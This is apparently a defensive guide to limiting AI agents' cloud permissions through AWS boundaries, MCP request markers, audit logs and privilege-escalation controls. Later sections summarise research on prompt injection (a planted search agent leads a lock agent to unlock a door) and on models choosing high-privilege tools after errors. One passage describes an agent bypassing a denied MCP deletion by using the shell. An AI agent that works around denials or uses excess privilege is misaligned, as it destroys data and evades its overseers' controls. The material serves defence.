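The "everyone" row is the easiest to get wrong. An administrator writes a wildcard (`*`) as the principal and then restricts it with a condition called `aws:PrincipalArn`, which checks the caller's role. Boundaries and session policies don't limit this form, even though it looks like another way to name the role and AWS's explanation first presents it as one. AWS also notes that if someone deletes the role and later creates another with the same name, the new role gets the access. A company that reuses the name `cleanup-agent` for a different agent could therefore give it the old agent's access.

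Naming a session in a policy also has a weakness, because the code that calls AssumeRole chooses the session's name. Suppose the secret's policy grants access to a session named `nightly`. Unless the company controls how sessions are named, any code that can assume the agent's role could call its session `nightly` and read the password, even with a session policy that allows only storage. AWS recommends naming roles instead of sessions wherever possible.

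An explicit deny always overrides a grant. In an AWS example, a user named Nikhil has a boundary that denies access to a bucket called `logs` and doesn't mention Secrets Manager. He still can't add files to the bucket if someone edits its policy to let him, but he can read a secret if someone edits that secret's policy to let him. A deny in the user's own policy has the same effect. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) describes a user whose policy denies him every bucket with "log" in its name, and that deny would override any grant on those buckets.

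Ana should therefore explicitly deny anything the agent must never do, because leaving an action out of the boundary blocks it only until somebody edits a policy on the resource to allow it. AWS lets a deny statement cover everything outside a list, so she doesn't need to name every secret and bucket in the company. Her boundary could deny all storage operations except those on `work`, and all other services except the few that the agent uses. She should check the list carefully, because the agent can't use a service she forgets, no matter what anyone grants.

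Ana can also move the backups to a separate AWS account. When the agent and the resource are in different accounts, AWS requires policies on both sides to allow the access, and the boundary limits what the agent's side can allow. A careless edit to the policy on `backups` would no longer let the agent in by itself. This also protects against careless edits to policies she has never seen.

Adding a boundary can remove access that the agent needs. Some bucket policies use the NotPrincipal element to deny everyone except a named principal. AWS warns that such a denial always blocks a principal with a boundary, even if the policy names it as the exception. If the policy on `work` has this form, the clean-up agent will lose access to the bucket as soon as Ana attaches the boundary. AWS recommends replacing NotPrincipal with a condition that checks the caller's role or user.

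### Where organisation-wide caps stop

Service control policies and resource control policies don't apply to the management account, which administers the organisation. An agent running there could delete a backup in that account even if a company-wide policy forbids it. The company shouldn't run agents or keep backups in the management account.

Neither cap limits service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. If the clean-up agent could configure one of these services, it might use the service to do something its own role doesn't allow. The agent's role and boundary should therefore exclude permission to change those services' settings.

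Service control policies also have a few exceptions for particular services. For instance, they can't restrict tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where customers pay people to do small jobs online. Only an agent's own role and boundary would limit what it does there, which could matter if it hires people to label data.

### Who can set a session policy?

Ben could give each clean-up session its own policy because he writes the agent's software, but Chen can't because Chen uses a ready-made coding assistant. AWS calls Ben's situation code-controlled and Chen's configuration-bound, and the difference determines which layers an operator can use.

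In a code-controlled agent, one deletion could work like this:

1. The model picks the "delete file" tool and supplies the name `temp/old.log`.
2. Ben's code writes a session policy that allows deleting that one file.
3. The code calls AssumeRole with the policy and receives temporary credentials.
4. The tool deletes the file with those credentials.

Even if the tool is faulty or an attacker has tampered with it, it can't use these credentials to delete anything else. The session policy doesn't help if the model picked the wrong file, because Ben's code copied the model's choice into the policy. The code should also check that the file is in `temp/`. Otherwise, a mistaken request to delete a finished report would produce credentials to do so.

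The credentials outlast the task, since AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes and deleting a file takes less than a second. A thief who stole credentials limited to `temp/old.log` could do little with them in the remaining time, but if the session policy covered all of `temp/`, the thief could empty the folder.

On AgentCore, the software runs under an execution role that operators can't narrow for each run through the service's settings. AWS suggests using this role for little more than writing logs and assuming a second role, which holds the permissions on the files. Ben's code adds the session policy when it assumes the second role. But if the agent also has a command shell in the same environment, it might find the execution role's credentials and call AssumeRole itself, without a session policy. It would then have everything that both the second role and its boundary allow, so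 the second role needs its own boundary.

An operator who configures a ready-made assistant has fewer choices. Chen edits `mcp.json` to name the AWS login the assistant's tools will use. He can't change how the assistant calls AWS or insert a session policy. The company therefore has to set the limits in advance by creating a narrow role for assistants, putting a boundary on it and telling staff to use it.

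That arrangement still depends on Chen choosing the right role. If he enters his administrator login because the narrow role keeps failing, the boundary on the narrow role has no effect. Ana could put a boundary on Chen's own role, but it would restrict him as well as the assistant. An organisation policy applies whichever role he chooses, but it also limits everyone else in the account. It is probably best to give assistants a separate account with its own organisation policy, and to keep Chen's broader credentials off the computer where the assistant runs.

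A company that runs its own MCP server falls between these cases. Its staff can't rewrite the assistant, but they can change the server so that it assumes a fixed role and adds a session policy to every call. Customers can't do this with the MCP servers that AWS runs, but AWS marks requests that pass through them, and policies can check for the mark.

AWS also pairs temporary limits with a boundary when an outside company needs access to a customer's account. In an example from AWS's *Understanding permissions*, a vendor sets up a data-processing system there. During set-up, temporary permissions let it create virtual machines, a bucket and a role. AWS compares these permissions to a session policy, because they limit access without granting any. The remaining role can start and stop the machines, read the input and write the results, and its boundary blocks anything more, even if someone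 later rewrites the role's policy. The vendor can't edit the boundary, so to change the limits it has to register a new one with AWS and send the customer a new request. The same method would suit a vendor whose agent works inside its customers' accounts, since each customer would have to agree before the agent's limits changed.

A boundary in this scheme can be at most 6,144 characters long, so it is poorly suited to listing hundreds of individual file paths. Ben's code can put those paths in session policies as it needs them.

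### Google Cloud's boundaries

Like AWS's permissions boundary, Google Cloud's principal access boundary policy attaches to identities and grants no permissions. But it limits only where a principal may act, according to Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies*. An administrator lists the allowed projects, folders or organisations, and can't specify operations such as reading or deleting.

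If `work` and `backups` are in the same project, this boundary can't separate them. Ana would first have to move the backups to another project. She also couldn't use it to stop the agent from creating roles in its own project. For that she could use a deny policy, which blocks named principals from using particular permissions. Google Cloud's *IAM policy types* explains that a deny policy also covers everything below the resource to which it is attached. The rule for a request is roughly:

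effective permissions = (what allow policies grant) ∩ (what the boundaries make eligible) − (what deny policies block).

When several Google boundaries apply to an agent, it is eligible to use every resource that any of them lists. Suppose Ana applies a boundary to the clean-up agent that lists only the agent's project. Later, a colleague creates a boundary for the backup software that lists the backup project, but applies it to everything in the folder that contains both projects. Google counts the agent identities in a folder's projects as part of the folder, so the clean-up agent becomes eligible to use the backup project too. The agent still needs a role there, but Ana's boundary no longer protects the backups if someone grants it a role by mistake. The colleague could have prevented this by applying the second boundary only to the backup software's identity.

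A principal with no boundary is eligible to use any resource on Google Cloud. If someone deletes the clean-up agent's only boundary to tidy up, the agent becomes eligible to use resources everywhere, including in other companies' organisations.

A boundary can't block every permission, only those its enforcement version covers. In Google's example, a boundary confines Lee to his employer's organisation, but its version can't block taking snapshots of jobs in Dataflow, a data-processing service, so Lee can still take them in other organisations where he has the right role. Google Cloud's *Permissions that principal access boundary policies block* lists what each version covers, so Ana can check whether the boundary's version covers every permission in the agent's role.

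New versions cover more permissions, but they apply to an existing boundary only if its administrator updates it or sets the version to `latest`. Google advises against `latest` because people might lose access unexpectedly. For an agent, an unexpected refusal is usually less harmful than a permission the boundary fails to block, so Ana might reasonably choose `latest` for a boundary that covers only agents. Even then, a new version can take up to four weeks to become the default.

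Google's system refuses a request if an error occurs while it checks the boundary. This happens most often with new identities, whose details take time to spread through the system. Ben might create an agent, see it fail and assume it needs a broader role, when he only has to wait and try again.

### Azure's deny assignments

Azure adds a principal's role assignments together and doesn't intersect them with a separate cap. If Ana gives the agent a broad role by mistake, the whole role takes effect unless a deny assignment or a condition on the role assignment stops it.

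An Azure deny assignment overrides every role. It can cover one identity or everyone, with named exceptions, which seems ideal for keeping an agent away from backups. But according to Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments*, as of December 2025 customers could create one only indirectly, by creating a deployment stack (a group of resources that Azure deploys and manages together) and choosing settings that deny changes to those resources.

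The three clouds' caps therefore work quite differently:

| | AWS permissions boundary | Google principal access boundary | Azure deny assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can limit | Operations and resources | Projects, folders and organisations | Operations within a scope |
| Effect of adding one where there was none | Keeps only what the boundary allows | Keeps only the resources it lists | Removes what it names |
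| Effect of adding another | A user or role can have only one | Can widen access | Removes more |
| Who can create one | The customer | The customer | Azure, or the customer through a deployment stack |

If Ana moves the clean-up agent from AWS to Azure, she can't bring its boundary along. She would have to keep the agent's role assignment small, with a scope that excludes the backups, and check that no other assignment widens its access. She could also put the storage for the backups in a deployment stack with deny settings. Deleting a stored file is a data operation in Azure, which those settings may not block, so she should test them by trying to delete a dummy backup.

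## Can a cloud tell an agent's action from a person's?

Suppose Chen sometimes deletes files from `work` by hand, so his AWS role allows it. He also uses a ready-made coding assistant and has entered his AWS login in its settings. When the assistant deletes a file, S3 receives a request from Chen's role, just as it would if he had deleted the file himself. Both requests come from the same principal, so an ordinary policy has to allow both or refuse both.

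A separate role for the assistant would fix this, as it does for other borrowed credentials, but Chen picks the login and may not pick the one with narrower permissions. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help much either, because Chen completes it when he signs in and the assistant then uses the same session. Ana needs some detail that differs between Chen's requests and the assistant's and that neither of them can change.

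### The markers that AWS adds

AWS supplies such a detail for requests that pass through the MCP servers it runs for customers. AWS launched four of these servers in preview at its 2025 conference. The most general, the AWS MCP Server, lets an agent call more than 15,000 AWS APIs. The company then introduced two markers, in a post that AWS News' *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (2026) dates to 2 March 2026:

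- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when a request came through any MCP server that AWS runs.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

Both are condition keys, which are named details of a request that a policy can test. A deletion through the AWS MCP Server works like this:

1. The assistant sends a tool call to the server, with a signature made from Chen's credentials.
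2. The server checks the signature.
3. The server adds the markers and forwards the request to S3 on Chen's behalf.
4. S3 checks the request against the company's policies, including any rule that tests the markers.

The assistant can't forge or remove the markers because AWS adds them after the request leaves the assistant's control. Another condition key, `aws:UserAgent`, names the program that sent a request, but the caller supplies that name. AWS warns against relying on it to block access. If Ana blocked the assistant's usual program name, the assistant could send a different one.

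A third key, `aws:IsMcpServiceAction`, is easy to confuse with these two. It applies when the MCP service checks permission for one of its own actions, and doesn't cover what the server then does in S3. A rule that tested this key to block file deletions there would have no effect.

### Refusing the assistant's deletion and allowing Chen's

Ana could attach this policy to Chen's role:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
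  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::work/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets Chen's role delete anything in `work`. The second denies deletion in any bucket if the request has the marker, and an explicit deny overrides the allow. (The sample policy that AWS published has a similar deny, but it allows only listing and reading. Someone who copied it would still need another policy to let Chen delete.) The result depends on how the request reaches S3:

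| Who deletes the file, and how | Marker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, on the AWS website | No | Allowed |
| The assistant, through the AWS MCP Server | Yes | Refused |
| The assistant, through an MCP server that the company runs | No | Allowed |
| The assistant, with a command in a shell | No | Allowed |

The marker therefore identifies the route a request took, which is only a rough guide to who made the decision. If Chen reads a file, decides to delete it and types its exact name into the assistant, the rule blocks the deletion. If the assistant picks a file by itself and deletes it from a shell, the rule treats the deletion as Chen's.

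Ana should deny deletion when the marker is true, as above, rather than allow it only when the marker is false. AWS's reference documentation lists the marker as false on direct calls, but AWS later wrote that direct calls have no marker. The deny rule works in both cases. The allow rule wouldn't treat a missing marker as false, so Chen could lose access.

Even AWS got this wrong in one of its own examples, which is for a company that wants agents to manage EKS, a service for running containers, only through the EKS MCP server. The March version denies every EKS request in which `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` is not equal to that server's name. A direct request has no value for that key, and AWS treats a missing value as "not equal", so the rule also blocks people who use EKS directly. The later version denies a request only if it also came through a managed MCP server, which limits the denial to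 agents. Anyone who copied the March version should probably replace it.

Ana also has to choose carefully which operations to deny. If Chen's role can write to `work`, the assistant could still destroy a file by overwriting it or by setting a rule that makes S3 delete old files automatically. It could also use the MCP server to start a Lambda function, a small program stored on AWS. If that function deletes files, it does so under its own role, and the request to S3 has no marker. Ana would have to deny the assistant permission to start that function.

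If Ana puts the same deny in an organisation policy, it covers whichever role Chen enters in the assistant's settings. The marker limits the deny to requests that come through the managed servers, so it doesn't restrict everyone else in the account. AWS also provides a version that denies every action through those servers, which would suit the account that holds the backups. If Ana prefers a resource control policy, AWS advises first checking that the service supports the markers in that type of policy.

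AWS also suggests a middle setting, in which agents can read freely but need approval to write. An IAM policy can only allow or refuse a request, so the company would have to build the approval step in other software.

### Session tags on a company's own server

An MCP server that the company runs itself doesn't add the markers, even if the company downloaded it from AWS. Its code has to label the requests instead. When the server calls AssumeRole, it can attach session tags, which are pairs of names and values that last as long as the temporary credentials. AWS's sample code attaches three, including `AccessType` with the value `AI`. Ana's deny statement then changes in one place:

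```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/AccessType": "AI" }
}
```

A session tag labels the session but restricts nothing until a policy checks for it, whereas a session policy restricts the credentials directly. The server can send both in the same call.

The weakness is that whoever calls AssumeRole chooses the tags. If Ben forgets them in one copy of the server, requests from that copy are unlabelled and the deny doesn't apply. If the server runs on Chen's laptop, Chen can edit its code, and so can an assistant with a command shell. The two methods therefore require trust in different people:

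| | Managed server with request markers | Company's own server with session tags |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds the label | AWS | The company's code |
| Work needed | Write the policy | Change the server's code and write the policy |
| Whom the company must trust | AWS, to run and patch the server and label every request | Whoever writes, hosts and patches the server, and the suppliers of the software it uses |
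| What leaves a request unlabelled | Going around the server | Going around the server, a forgotten tag or altered code |

Ana can make the second method more reliable by tagging the role itself. The `aws:PrincipalTag` condition also checks a role's permanent tags, so the deny would apply even if Ben's code attached no session tags. But a session tag with the same name overrides the permanent one, so the role's trust policy shouldn't let the server pass session tags. Ana would then lose some detail, such as a tag naming the particular server.

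If the company's server has its own role, Ana could leave deletion out of that role's policy, which is simpler than using a tag. Tags are more useful when the company has many agent roles, because one rule on the `backups` bucket could refuse every tagged session, including those of roles created later.

### What the audit log shows

CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, records a deletion under Chen's role whether Chen or the assistant made it. If the request went through a managed server, the record also has the server's name in three fields, `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent`, so an investigator can filter for such requests. The server's name replaces the network address, so the record doesn't show which computer the assistant was running on.

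The MCP server's own records can fill that gap. According to AWS, the server logs the caller, the source address, the tool, an exact copy of the parameters and a session identifier for each tool call. The copied parameters are valuable in an investigation, but they may contain confidential text, so the company should limit who can read these logs.

Ana gets little of this without changing the settings. CloudTrail separates management events, such as creating a role, from data events, such as deleting a stored file. By default, a trail (a continuing log that CloudTrail saves to storage) includes management events but no data events, according to AWS's *EventSelector*. AWS classes both the requests that managed MCP servers forward and the servers' records of tool calls as data events, so Ana has to switch on data events for both buckets and for the MCP server. According to AWS, the basic settings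 cover only S3 files, Lambda functions and DynamoDB tables, and a trail can't mix basic and advanced settings, so she should use the advanced settings throughout.

The classification varies by server. A sample from AWS shows that the MCP server for SageMaker Unified Studio, a data and AI workspace, records its tool calls as management events. *CloudTrail*, an AWS training exercise, has people look for `CalledViaAWSMCP` in the event data as well as the three fields above. Ana should send a harmless request through each server the company uses and check where it appears. Otherwise, an empty search result could mean either that no agent did anything or that logging was off.

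Session tags are harder to trace because they appear in the record of the AssumeRole call but not in the record of the deletion. The investigator has to connect the two records through the session's name. AWS's sample code calls every session `mcp-server-session`, so if several sessions overlap, the name doesn't show which one deleted the file. Ben should give each session a unique name.

These records show which role and server the deletion came through, but not whether Chen asked for it. That information would have to come from the assistant's own history.

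### Requests that go around the server

AWS states that the markers and session tags cover only requests that pass through an MCP server. If the assistant runs `aws s3 rm` in a shell, or runs a Python script that calls S3, the request goes straight to S3 with Chen's credentials and no marker.

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose Chen asks the assistant to clear out old reports, and the MCP server returns an "access denied" error. An agent that treats errors as obstacles to work around may well try the same deletion from the shell, where it will succeed. A deny rule that covers only one of the two routes could push the agent to use the one that leaves less evidence.

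AWS recommends removing general-purpose tools such as the shell from agents that need only MCP servers. That is practical for a clean-up agent but hard for a coding assistant, which needs a shell to run tests. InfoQ (2026) reported that the AWS MCP Server can run an agent's Python code in a sandbox that has no access to the local files or shell. This removes one reason to give an agent a shell for AWS work.

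The assistant's role therefore has to be safe without the markers, so it should leave out `s3:DeleteObject`. Chen can't delete anything with that role either, so he needs a second role for his own work, with credentials that the assistant can't reach. The markers are then a second safeguard if Chen enters the wrong role, and they make the mistake visible in the log.

Separate identities also work on Azure and Google Cloud, but these two markers work only in AWS policies. A company whose agents borrow people's logins on another cloud should ask whether the provider itself labels agents' requests, and whether access policies can test that label or only logs show it. A label that the agent's own software supplies would have the same weakness as `aws:UserAgent`.

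### Signing in without stored credentials

The main change to the AWS MCP Server since May 2026 makes it easier to keep Chen's credentials away from the assistant. In May, an assistant such as Claude Code connected through a proxy, a small program on the developer's machine that signed requests with the developer's AWS credentials. An assistant with shell access could also use those credentials directly.

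Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026) dates OAuth support to 9 July 2026. Chen now approves the assistant in his browser, and the assistant receives a one-hour access token. According to AWS, the token contains encrypted AWS credentials that the assistant can't read, and AWS ties the token to that assistant, the MCP server and Chen's session. If the laptop has no other AWS credentials, the shell should be unable to sign a direct request to S3, which leaves the marked route as the only one.

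That benefit is easy to lose. OAuth doesn't support switching between several AWS accounts in one session, so people who need to switch still use the proxy and its stored credentials. AWS can also reuse a sign-in already active in the browser, so an assistant that controls Chen's browser might obtain more access than he approved. And OAuth doesn't narrow Chen's permissions. In Classmethod's test, the assistant had all the permissions of the IAM role.

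The CloudTrail log also records which program asked for the token, and later requests include a sign-in session identifier, `aws:SignInSessionArn`. Ana can use that identifier to trace a deletion to one approval by Chen and the program he approved. AWS has also extended OAuth sign-in to a second managed server, which its sales partners use.

The identifier also helps in an emergency. Ana can revoke the assistant's refresh token, but AWS notes that an existing access token keeps working for up to an hour. To stop the assistant immediately, she can add a policy that denies every request from that sign-in session.

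## How is privilege escalation prevented?

Privilege escalation means gaining effective permissions beyond those a principal was meant to have. Preventing it mostly means controlling who can change permissions, create identities and assign them. For example, Ana can cut off the assistant's session because she is allowed to edit policies and the assistant isn't. If the assistant could edit them too, it could undo the denial and remove her other limits on it.

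### Escalation and misuse

Suppose the clean-up agent deletes a colleague's unsaved draft from `work/temp/`. This is a bad mistake, but Ana meant the agent to delete files there, so it misused a permission it properly held. If the agent added `backups` to its own role and then deleted a backup, that would be escalation. If Ana wrote the role too broadly, the agent has excess permissions but did nothing to gain them.

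The draft and the backups need different remedies. Asking for Chen's approval might have saved the draft, but it wouldn't stop the agent from editing its role, because nobody asks Chen about role changes. Rules about who may edit roles would protect the backups but not the draft.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines escalation much more widely, as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request. If Chen asks for a list of temporary files and the agent also deletes one, the deletion counts as escalation even though the role allows it. A cloud's IAM system can't apply this definition because it has no access to Chen's request.

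### Four routes and their controls

| Route | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one's own policy | The clean-up agent adds `backups` to its role | Withhold permission to edit policies, and put a boundary on the role that the agent can't edit |
| Creating a stronger identity | Ben creates a role that can read the payroll, then uses it | Allow new roles only if they have a set boundary |
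| Attaching a stronger role to a service | Ben runs his own program under the backup software's role | Limit which roles he can attach, and to which services |
| Acting through a more powerful agent | The clean-up agent asks the backup agent to delete a backup | Check the permissions of every agent in the chain |

AWS lists missing boundaries among the common mistakes with agents, because without them an agent may create or modify policies and escalate its privileges. The agent's role must also permit those changes, but roles sometimes gain such permissions, as the clean-up agent's role did when a set-up script needed to create roles. AWS therefore recommends a boundary on every agent role. The boundary should not allow any IAM operations, or the agent might be able to edit it.

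Attaching a role to a service is easier to overlook as a way to escalate privileges. Many AWS services run under a role that the customer chooses, and the person choosing it needs a permission called `iam:PassRole`. Ben might have no access to `backups` but be able to write a program and choose its role. If he chooses the backup software's role, his program can do whatever that software can. AWS therefore advises against letting anyone pass a role with more permissions than they should have.

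AWS warns that a wildcard in the `iam:PassRole` permission lets its holder pass any role in the account. A sample policy from AWS lets a user pass only one named role to one named service. Ana could let Ben pass only roles in a folder-like path called `agents/`, and only to the service that runs agents. She then has to keep other teams from storing powerful roles under that path.

### Letting Ben create agent roles

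So far Ana has assigned every agent's role herself. With dozens of agents, she would become a bottleneck and wouldn't know what each one needs. AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* describes the same problem in companies where a central team creates every role. But giving Ben unrestricted permission to manage roles would be dangerous. AWS's *Delegate permission management to developers by using IAM permissions boundaries* warns that a developer with this permission could attach an administrator policy to a role, by accident or on purpose, and gain full access to the account.

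AWS's solution is to let the developer create roles only within a boundary. In its worked example, an administrator called María lets a colleague called Zhang create users. For agent roles, Ana would start by writing a boundary called `AgentBoundary`. It allows listing and reading files in `work` and deleting them in `work/temp/`, and it explicitly denies everything in `backups` and all IAM operations. She then gives Ben this policy:

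```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "iam:CreateRole",
        "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
        "iam:DetachRolePolicy",
        "iam:PutRolePolicy",
        "iam:DeleteRolePolicy",
        "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agents/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
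          "iam:PermissionsBoundary":
            "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentBoundary"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:CreatePolicyVersion",
        "iam:DeletePolicy",
        "iam:DeletePolicyVersion",
        "iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion"
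      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentBoundary"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets Ben create and change roles under `agents/`, provided they have Ana's boundary. The second stops him from removing a boundary, and the third stops him from rewriting this one. Suppose he now needs a role for a new reporting agent:

1. Ben asks AWS to create `report-agent` and forgets the boundary. His request has no value for `iam:PermissionsBoundary`, so the condition isn't met and the "allow" doesn't apply. AWS refuses the request and creates nothing.
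2. Ben repeats the request with `AgentBoundary`, and AWS creates the role.
3. He isn't sure which storage operations the agent needs, so he attaches a policy that allows all of them. AWS accepts it.
4. The agent tries to read a backup. Its policy allows this, but the boundary denies it, so the request fails.

Zhang makes the same mistake in AWS's version. He tries to create a user with full IAM access but no permissions boundary, and gets an "access denied" error. When he adds the boundary, AWS creates the user, but the new user still can't create other users or edit their own policies.

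The policy also covers Ben's other ways around the limit:

| Ben's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the boundary on `report-agent` with a looser one | Refused, because only `AgentBoundary` meets the condition |
| Remove the boundary from `report-agent` | Refused by an explicit deny |
| Add `backups` to `AgentBoundary` | Refused by an explicit deny |
| Attach an administrator policy to his own role | Refused, because his role isn't under `agents/` |
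| Attach an administrator policy to `report-agent` | Allowed, but the boundary still limits the agent |

Replacing a boundary and removing it are separate operations, so it is easy to block one and leave the other open. The sample policy in AWS's blog post on when to use boundaries allows only `iam:CreateRole` and denies removal. Customers add whatever else their developers need. If Ana added `iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary` without the condition, Ben could replace a role's boundary with a looser one, even though he couldn't remove it. A template in AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* avoids this by putting all six role operations under the condition, as Ana's policy does.

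AWS's example with Zhang has a different gap. To help colleagues who can't sign in, he can create access keys for any user except María, whom the policy exempts by name. If the company hires a second administrator and gives her an ordinary IAM user, Zhang could create a key for her account and act as her until someone updates the policy. The policy would be safer if it listed the users he may help.

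AWS's sources also disagree about whether Ben should have a boundary. Zhang has one, so he can't do much even though his own policy grants every IAM operation. The blog post generally advises against putting boundaries on developers, because they do so many different things that the boundary could exceed its size limit. Ana could satisfy both by creating a small, separate role with a boundary, which Ben would use only when he needed to manage agent roles.

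### What Ana trusts Ben with

Even if Ben's own role gives him no access to the files in `work`, he can create an agent role that reads all of them, because AWS checks only that the new role has the right boundary, not whether Ben has the same permissions. In AWS's example, Zhang can likewise create a user who can access storage that he can't, and AWS concludes that María effectively trusts him with that storage.

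Ben's reach earlier included the permissions of every agent he could edit. It now includes every agent he could create, so the upper bound is roughly

Reach(Ben) = P(Ben) ∪ B,

where P(Ben) is what his own roles allow and B is what `AgentBoundary` allows. (A policy on a bucket or secret can add to this by granting access directly to a role session.) Before Ana adds anything to the boundary, she should ask whether she would trust Ben with it.

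The boundary lets Ben design access that he doesn't need day to day. If AWS had instead required new roles to stay within their creator's own permissions, Ben would have needed permission to delete real files before he could build a clean-up agent. He was given only a test copy to keep him away from those files.

Ana can make it harder for Ben to use that access himself. Ben writes the trust policy when he creates a role, so he could name himself in it. An explicit deny on his own role can stop him from assuming any role under `agents/`. Ana can also keep `iam:PassRole` for live agents to herself, so that Ben designs a role and she puts it into service. She should check the trust policy then, in case it names a colleague or another program.

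AWS suggests writing several boundaries for different kinds of work and letting developers choose among them. This keeps each role narrower, but it doesn't reduce how much the developer must be trusted. If Ben can choose between a boundary for file agents and one for payroll agents, he can create a role of each kind, so Ana is trusting him with both sets of permissions.

The same policy would work for an agent that creates roles for other agents. AWS advises assuming that an agent may use any permission it has, so Ana should expect the agent to create a role with everything the boundary allows. Giving an agent permission to create roles is therefore little different from giving it all of B.

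### Acting through a stronger agent

A boundary on the clean-up agent doesn't limit the backup agent. If the backup agent deletes an old backup at the clean-up agent's request, it becomes a confused deputy.

*CAPMAS* (2026), a proposed design for systems of several agents, has a strict rule for this. A delegated action may use only the permissions that every participant in the chain holds. For agents a₁ to aₖ, the effective permissions are

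P(a₁) ∩ P(a₂) ∩ … ∩ P(aₖ).

The clean-up agent can't delete backups, so under this rule its requests to the backup agent can't delete them either. But the rule also prevents an agent from delegating work it isn't allowed to do itself. If Chen's report agent asks a mail agent to send the report, the report agent needs permission to send mail too. An agent that coordinates ten specialists would need all their permissions combined, which makes it a more attractive target, and it is often the agent that reads the most text from outside.

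Companies probably have to build such checks themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) compared four widely used agent frameworks and found that three had no built-in way to confine agents and the fourth had only a partial one. The paper also describes a commercial product that addresses the problem, so its authors have a reason to emphasise the gap.

### Labels and paths

Ji and colleagues take a different approach, which looks at where a request came from. Their framework, SEAgent, is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules applies whatever the individual agents decide. It works in four steps:

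1. **Label.** Each tool gets labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy and personal. Each agent gets a label for trustworthiness, and each database gets labels for trustworthiness and privacy.
2. **Track.** As the agents work on a user's request, SEAgent draws a graph of who sent information to whom.
3. **Match.** When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent compares the path leading to that call with its policies.
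4. **Decide.** It blocks the call, allows it or asks the user. If no policy matches, it allows the call.

In one test, a user who has a smart lock at home installs a browser app whose search agent contains hidden instructions from its maker. When the user runs a search, the search agent asks the other agents to unlock the front door, and the lock agent complies. Checking the lock agent's role alone would not prevent this, because the agent is trustworthy and has permission to unlock the door. SEAgent detects a path from an unverified agent, through the lock agent, to a highly sensitive tool, and one of its policies blocks every such path, however many agents are in between.

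Ji and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded on two public benchmarks. They compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart and has a language model plan the work:

| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in tool results (AgentDojo, all tasks) | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Planted instructions to steal financial data (InjecAgent) | 46.08% | 0% | 0% |
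| Planted text in a database, aimed at physical harm (extended InjecAgent) | 80.00% | 54.55% if the planner reads it, 4.71% if an isolated tool does | 0% |

The zeros depend on correct labels, which a language model drafted and people checked. The policies also target the same kinds of attack as the benchmarks. The results show that the mechanism works on attacks its designers anticipated, but they don't show whether it works when a tool is mislabelled or the attack is of a new kind.

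The evidence is weaker for multi-agent systems. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for privilege escalation attacks in these systems, so they relied on the smart-lock case. They also ran a larger multi-agent test on travel and mortgage tasks, but without labels or policy enforcement, because a language model simulated the tools. That test measured speed, cost and task success, but not how often the policies would block legitimate work between agents.

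Ji and colleagues measured false alarms for a single agent on a set of everyday tasks and found only two. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also let text planted there lead to sensitive actions.

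SEAgent seems to reduce correctness more when its memory component is on. Average correctness fell from 72.97% for the undefended agent to 68.29%, which Ji and colleagues call a modest difference. But on tasks that needed two tools, it fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, a drop that would be noticeable to a company whose agents mostly do such tasks.

SEAgent is also less mandatory than its name suggests. When it asks the user about a blocked path, one option is "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception. More specific policies take priority, so the exception overrides a general rule against such paths. On AWS, an explicit deny would still override the exception. If Chen could choose that option for the clean-up agent, he could change the company's security rules with one click when he was tired, so only Ana should be able to grant permanent exceptions.

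### Do agents escalate only when attacked?

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation to include unnecessary actions that an agent takes independently. To limit the scope of their work, they assume that agents take unnecessary actions only when an outside attacker prompts them. Most of SEAgent's policies therefore match paths that begin with an untrusted agent, tool or database. If an agent takes an unnecessary action after reading only trusted sources, usually no policy matches and SEAgent allows the action.

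Three benchmarks from 2026 suggest that the assumption is wrong. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) gave 11 models six tools for each of 544 simulated tasks. Three tools had low privileges and three had high privileges, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of the tasks while a low-privilege one was still available.

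This got worse when the researchers made low-privilege tools fail temporarily with harmless errors, such as a connection error. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but it turned to one in 13 tasks after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. An assistant that switches to the shell after getting an error from an MCP server would be following the same pattern. Instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection after such failures, while extra training helped more.

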